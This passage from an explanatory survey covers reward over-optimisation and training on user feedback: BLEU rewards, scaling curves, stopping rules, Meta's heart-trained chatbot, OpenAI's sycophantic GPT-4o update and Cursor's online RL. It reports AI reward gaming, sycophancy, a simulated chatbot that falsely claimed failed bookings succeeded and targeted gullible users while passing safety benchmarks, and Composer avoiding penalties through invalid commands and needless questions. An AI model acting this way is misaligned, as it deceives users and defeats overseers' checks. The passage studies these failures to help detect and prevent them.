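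Human judges then compared the fully repaired model with the starting model. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the repaired model in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, with ties in 34%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the repaired model in 51% and the starting model in 10%, with ties in 39%. The improvement therefore looks real. The judges saw no translations from the intermediate models, so we don't know how they would have judged the third row.

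The spBLEU result is not fully independent evidence, because Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose which language pairs to train on and how much weight to give word alignment. The language identifier was part of both the reward and the evaluation, so an output it wrongly identified as being in the target language would have passed the language check in both.

### BLEU as a reward for chat answers

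Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, got good results using BLEU as a reward for a chat assistant, although it seems a poor choice when a question can have countless good answers. They first tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five reference answers written by strong language models, BLEU matched the users' preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

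They then trained three language models on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU against one reference answer or the reward model as the score. The table gives average results on four benchmarks, where another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random scores | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation of reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
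| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The runs with random scores rule out the possibility that any reward would have helped. The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced each answer. The first judged the BLEU-trained answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases and the second in 52.5%, so the second preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5%.

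Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms for succeeding where earlier work with BLEU had failed. The references probably matter most. An answer in the wrong language, or one that repeats the question, shares few word sequences with a good reference, so the tricks that worked on MetricX would score poorly on BLEU. A reference from a strong model also has correct facts and a suitable format, and matching these raises an answer's BLEU score.

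The choice of prompts also mattered. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts where its BLEU scores had been lowest, but 33.4, slightly below the untrained model, after training on those where they had been highest. BLEU seems useful for turning bad answers into decent ones, but useless or harmful once the answers already resemble the references.

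Training also lasted only 1,250 steps, and the researchers didn't fully explore longer runs. In one small sign of drift, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a latent habit. They removed such openers before the human comparison, so the annotators didn't judge them.

### The curve of over-optimisation

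These cases compare a few versions of a system, whereas Gao and colleagues measured the whole course of training. This required far more quality judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained each language model on the scores of one smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure the quality of its answers.

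To measure how far training had moved a system, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting policy $P_0$:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \hat y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)}{P_0(\hat y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence from the original assistant is zero if nothing has changed. For example, if an assistant used to flatter half the time and now always does, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

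They tested two ways of using the scores. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. The other was reinforcement learning with a policy gradient method. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the received score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

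$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how much the reward model's errors reduce it later. The second formula probably doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

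Setting the derivatives to zero gives the turning points:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Substituting them back shows how much of the maximum gain remains at other distances.

| Distance $d$ as a multiple of the turning point | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
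| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.7 | below the start | 0% |

Without a penalty on distance, $K$ grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the formula, training for half the ideal time still gives most of the benefit, but training for nearly three times the ideal time loses all of it.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

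The main limitation is that the gold model isn't a person. The small reward models resembled it in design, so they may have had more in common with it than any reward model has with human judges. Gao and colleagues also note that the experiment leaves out a second gap between the labels and what people really want, which arises when raters choose answers that only look right.

### Later tests of the curve

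*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in Direct Preference Optimization and related methods. It measured the objective as the share of comparisons that a system's answers won, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in $K$. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain. Correcting for length, a feature that weaker models exploited heavily, didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

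Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

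$M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. For a small distance, the limit grows with $\sqrt{K}$, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Beyond about $\log(1 + 2pM)$ nats, moving further can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best.

If $p$ is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a distance of about 7.6 nats and a million support 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only 14%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, formulas of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain.

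The theorem explains why gains must level off, but it doesn't predict how far quality falls afterwards. Designers also can't observe $p$, so the result can help them decide how much to extend a distance limit when they collect more data, but not what the first limit should be. The objective was again a reward model.

### Keeping one judgement out of training

For any training run on user scores, the cases above suggest setting aside a judgement of quality that the system never trains on, plotting it against the user score, deciding in advance when to stop, and limiting how far the system may move from its starting point.

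The best held-out judgement is a blind comparison by people who can recognise the errors that matter, but it takes many hours. Making 400 comparisons for each of ten saved versions would take about 67 hours at one minute per comparison. An automatic metric takes almost no human work, but it has to differ in kind from the reward, as spBLEU did from MetricX. Designers can run the metric on every saved version and have people judge a few of them.

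Held-out judgements can miss the problem when they share a fault with the reward. If flattery raises the scores that both users and judges give, both curves rise. Held-out judgements also become less reliable when designers reuse them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions are equal in quality to the starting model, and judges compare each with it 400 times. Each result has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will seem to win about 54% of the time. Designers therefore need fresh inputs and fresh judgements for the final evaluation. A metric is no longer held out once designers add it to the reward. *MT-R1-Zero* includes a reward that adds BLEU-like and learned metrics together, which may be harder to exploit but leaves neither as an independent check.

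### Plotting the two curves

Designers should plot the received score and the held-out judgement for each saved version against its distance from the starting model. They should use the same inputs each time and generate outputs the way users will get them, because a system can look better under sampling even when its most probable output has not changed. If the received score rises while the held-out judgement stays flat, the system may be learning only the score's errors. If the held-out judgement falls, training has passed the point where quality peaked.

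Saving and evaluating versions takes storage and computing time. The main weakness is that averages hide faults confined to a few users or kinds of input, so the plot should also have separate curves for important groups. A program can also compute output length, the share of outputs in the wrong language and the most common opening words across all outputs. These counts would have revealed most of the faults in the translation and chat studies, but they only catch faults that someone thought to count, so a person still has to read a sample from each version.

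### A stopping rule set in advance

Designers who wait to see the curves before deciding when to stop can pick a measure that favours continuing. When Liu and colleagues increased the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.88 to 19.71 while both learned metrics got worse, so they could have defended opposite choices depending on the metric. They went by spBLEU, partly because training had optimised a learned metric. A rule written before the run would settle which metric to follow.

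One possible rule is to have judges compare each new version with the best earlier one, and to stop and return to the earlier version if the new one wins less than 45% of 400 comparisons. That threshold is two standard errors below an even split. If the two versions are equally good, each check has about a 2% chance of stopping the run by mistake, or roughly 20% over ten checks. If the new version's true win rate is 47%, the rule stops the run only about one time in five. Comparing with the best earlier version, rather than the latest one, lets a slow decline accumulate until the judges can see it.

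Designers can fit Gao and colleagues' formula to the first few versions and use the calculated turning point to decide when judges should check more often. The calculation can't replace those checks, because for reinforcement learning the turning point depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If the true ratio is 3 and the estimate is 3.3, the calculated turning point is 35% too far away.

### Limiting the distance

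Designers usually keep a system near its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the received score and maximising $J(\theta) - \lambda K$, where $K$ measures how far the system has moved and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then needs extra memory to hold the starting model and extra computation to calculate its probabilities. A strong penalty also holds back real improvement.

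A penalty reduces the damage from a misleading score, but optimising the score still lowers quality. The assistant in the earlier example starts by answering plainly (quality 0.7, average rating 0.7) half the time and with flattery (quality 0.5, average rating 0.8) the other half. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best policy under the penalised score is found by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{R/0.1}$ and rescaling. The share of flattering answers rises to 73% and the average quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Without the penalty, it would fall to 0.50.

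Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given distance, it raised the received score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The translator that answered in the wrong language 92% of the time was also trained with a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, so a weak penalty can fail to prevent a serious flaw.

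Distance is also a crude measure of change. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted shift can change behaviour substantially, while a large one may affect neither score. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a limit that suits one method won't suit the other. Mixing in supervised training, as in the 2017 summariser, is a more useful constraint because it pulls the system towards text that people wrote, but it requires reference texts.

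Once quality has peaked, further progress requires another round of training, and each round needs new ratings of the system's current outputs and a new reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gain, if the constants stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. At the old turning point, two rounds would give 1.7 times the gain of one. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

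## Learning from the users of deployed assistants

An assistant with millions of users receives feedback on its outputs every day. Some users press a rating button, but the rest of the feedback is behaviour that developers have to interpret, such as a repeated question or a deleted line of code.

### What users leave behind

A thumbs up or down records what someone thought of an answer right after reading it. It comes only from people who bother to press the button, and they can't mark an answer down for a mistake they haven't noticed.

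Emoji reactions are less clearly judgments of a response's quality. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand gets one. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People often add them at the end of a chat, so a heart may be a way of saying goodbye.

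Return visits can be measured for every user, including those who never press a feedback button. Han and colleagues checked which feedback signals correlated with new users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in the share with a thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share with a thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who like the product from the start may both leave hearts and come back. Return visits also happen too late to be credited to any one answer, and people may return out of habit.

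Follow-up messages are more informative, because a user who rephrases a request often explains what was wrong. Three studies counted such feedback in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and got very different results.

- *WildReward* (2026) found criticism in 17% of follow-up messages.
- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the messages. By their figures, 36% of follow-ups were new attempts that contained feedback.
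- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

The studies drew different samples and defined feedback differently. Automatic detection is also unreliable. In the hand-labelled conversations, the language model that Liu, Zhang and Choi used detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. In both of the larger counts, though, praise was rare, at under 2% of follow-ups.

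The feedback in users' follow-up messages can also be wrong. *WildReward* describes users who criticise an assistant for correctly refusing a request, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found users who praised it for harmful answers they had tricked it into giving. But refusals made up less than 3% of the answers Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled, and were about as common before praise as before criticism, so they explain little of the noise in the feedback.

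Coding assistants get the most frequent feedback. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model that makes these suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day. Rejection is harder to define than acceptance. In an open-source version of this set-up, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so an interruption can be recorded as a rejection. Acceptance shows that the code looked right to the programmer. Whether the code stays in the project is better evidence of its quality, but a security flaw can also stay there for years.

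### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains on one of these signals and releases the result. They trained a reward model on a million Meta AI conversations, with extra examples of hearts so that hearts made up 10% of the data. It learned to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Users rate single answers, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons, but in a test on a public dataset, a reward model trained on separate ratings was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on pairs.

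They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
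|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller rise, 9.7%, has a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many, so the 9.7% rise could be chance. The 28% rise is too large to dismiss as chance.

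The heart-trained versions were more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. These versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row, including to users who had typed gibberish.

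The reward model predicted hearts fairly well. Its average score had correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts. For the two heart-trained versions, the predicted probability of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, fairly close to the real increases. Hearts tracked quality less well. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight. They describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, which is generous given that fall. The live trial measured success by hearts, so it can't show whether users were better off, and the results don't include return visits.

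### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

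OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, including most tests of behaviour, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model because of the good test and trial results, despite the staff's concerns, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

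By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is an authoritative source on what it added, tested and decided, though it published no figures. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, more careful account, it gave what it called an early assessment, saying it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but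 OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Neither account reports training an otherwise identical version without the thumbs signal. If that version had been just as sycophantic, the other changes would be the cause. The episode is therefore probably weaker evidence than it seems that user ratings can corrupt a model. It is stronger evidence about testing, because OpenAI's user trials look at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. The release test therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward, and an assistant that had learned to please users would probably pass it.

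OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the user trial looks good.

### Learning which users to mislead

People noticed the change in GPT-4o partly because the update affected everyone. Williams and colleagues showed how a change could stay hidden by affecting few users. Their simulated chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in only 2% of its users.

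The simulated users rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot started as a safety-trained Llama model.

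In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed with an error that users couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

The chatbot could target gullible users without knowing that they were gullible. In one therapy experiment, gullible users and other users differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Hiding user profiles from an assistant would therefore not reliably prevent targeting.

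Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues built these settings so that harmful answers would earn good ratings, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail. The experiments therefore don't show how often real users would reward an assistant for harming them.

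### Do complaints in chat logs improve a model?

A complaint such as "label the y-axis" contains much more information than a thumbs down. Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite answers using what users said next, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. As a control, they trained another version on answers that the model wrote without seeing the user's comment or the original answer.

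| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's comment | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using the user's comment | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Language models judged both tests. In the first, the judge was given the user's earlier conversations and estimated which answer that user would prefer. The second, AlpacaEval, tests how well a model follows instructions in general rather than for a particular user. Most of the improvement came without the comments, which added 5.7 points on the first test and only half a point on the second.

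The log contained ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues replaced them with answers from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. A user's complaint about a missing label was therefore attached to a different answer, which might have had the label. This could have made the comments look less useful than they are.

Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers to 20,000 prompts and trained two smaller models to imitate those answers. The table shows the results with WildChat prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher is better on both benchmarks.

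| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Towards praised answers, away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

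Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, hand-written questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Much of the gain came from imitating a better system, as with eBay's product titles, and random prompts often worked as well for this as prompts that had drawn complaints.

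Both studies are consistent with the view that a complaint is evidence of what one person wanted, but much weaker evidence of what makes an answer good in general. That is useful for a personal assistant, but neither study shows a clear benefit for a model that serves everyone.

### Coding assistants retrained within hours

Cursor's developers use acceptance and rejection directly as a reward for Tab. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

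$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model gains from a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A reward equal to the acceptance rate would be much easier to game, since a model could score perfectly by making only one obvious suggestion a day.

Policy gradient training requires outputs from the current model, so the company releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the number of unwanted suggestions fell by about 30%.

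Composer, Cursor's agent for larger programming tasks, edits files and runs commands by itself. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. In live comparisons, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The paper gives no margins of error.

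Composer's developers also disclose two ways it gamed its reward. In one case, the training system originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. Training made failed attempts less likely but never penalized invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

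In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The developers noticed the fall while monitoring and changed the reward, and the share then stabilised. They don't explain the new formula.

Unnecessary questions can have other causes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent on tasks where a simulated user withheld information, so the agent sometimes had to ask for it. The agent then asked needless questions in ordinary conversations too. Meta's heart-trained chatbots, by contrast, asked fewer questions than before. None of these rewards measured whether a question was worth asking.

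Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with gaming the score when users are trying to finish real work, because each exploit shows up as a problem the developers can fix. This is plausible for faults that users notice or that change a simple count, but it doesn't cover code that works today and fails next year.

### When users are good judges

The best argument for user signals is that paid raters don't know what users need. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from the public's. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat were more varied than those in two standard annotated datasets, though only slightly more varied than those in one of them. Cursor's developers say they can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than they can simulate the programmer.

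The argument is strongest where users can check the output immediately. Programmers know what they were about to type, so pressing Tab is good evidence that a suggestion matched it. The argument is weaker for advice about health, money or relationships, where users may not be able to tell a pleasing answer from a good one for months. Hearts were most common in roughly this kind of conversation, and OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

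### Comparing the repairs

Combining user signals with other rewards is the approach with the best evidence, because Meta compared different weights for the user signals in a randomised trial. The lower weight did less damage, but helpfulness still fell by about 5%, and the gain in hearts might be due to chance. OpenAI suspects that its own combination failed because the new signals weakened the main one.

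How developers combine signals also matters, because in a weighted sum a high score for charm can make up for a low one for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this. The Beam developers multiplied their preference reward by factors from two graders. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless questions, and the other penalised withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. They based the strength of each penalty on how often the grader's flags matched human labels, and the needless questions became less common.

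Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety data into the training set, up to 75% of the examples. Adding this data reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the problem was fixed.

Filtering the feedback has mixed results. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. In a separate comparison, training gained 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without. Most of the gain required the filter, so the result depended heavily on a reward model's judgement as well as the users'. Han and colleagues tried to remove hearts that rewarded unsafe answers and saw only marginal improvement.

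When Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. Developers could filter out susceptible users instead, but they would have to identify those users and would lose their legitimate complaints. Narrowing the pool of users too far may also make training less effective, since Jin and colleagues found that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten.

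Asking users again later is attractive in theory, but little evidence supports it. In its first account, OpenAI said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it reported no results. Cursor applies the same idea to behaviour by measuring whether edits stay in the code. Waiting helps only if the user eventually learns the truth. A traveller will discover a false booking at the airport, but someone whose bad idea the assistant praised may never connect the consequences with the praise. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as return visits are much harder to predict from individual answers.

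The main evidence for expert review before release is the GPT-4o episode, in which testers sensed a problem that the offline tests and the user trial had missed. This is one case seen in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had the same feeling about models that turned out to be fine. A vague impression is also easy to overrule. Reviewers would be harder to ignore if they counted how often the behavior they suspected occurred, for example how often the new model endorses a plainly bad plan compared with the old one. Cursor's developers used a similar measure, the share of responses with edits, to catch Composer avoiding risky work.
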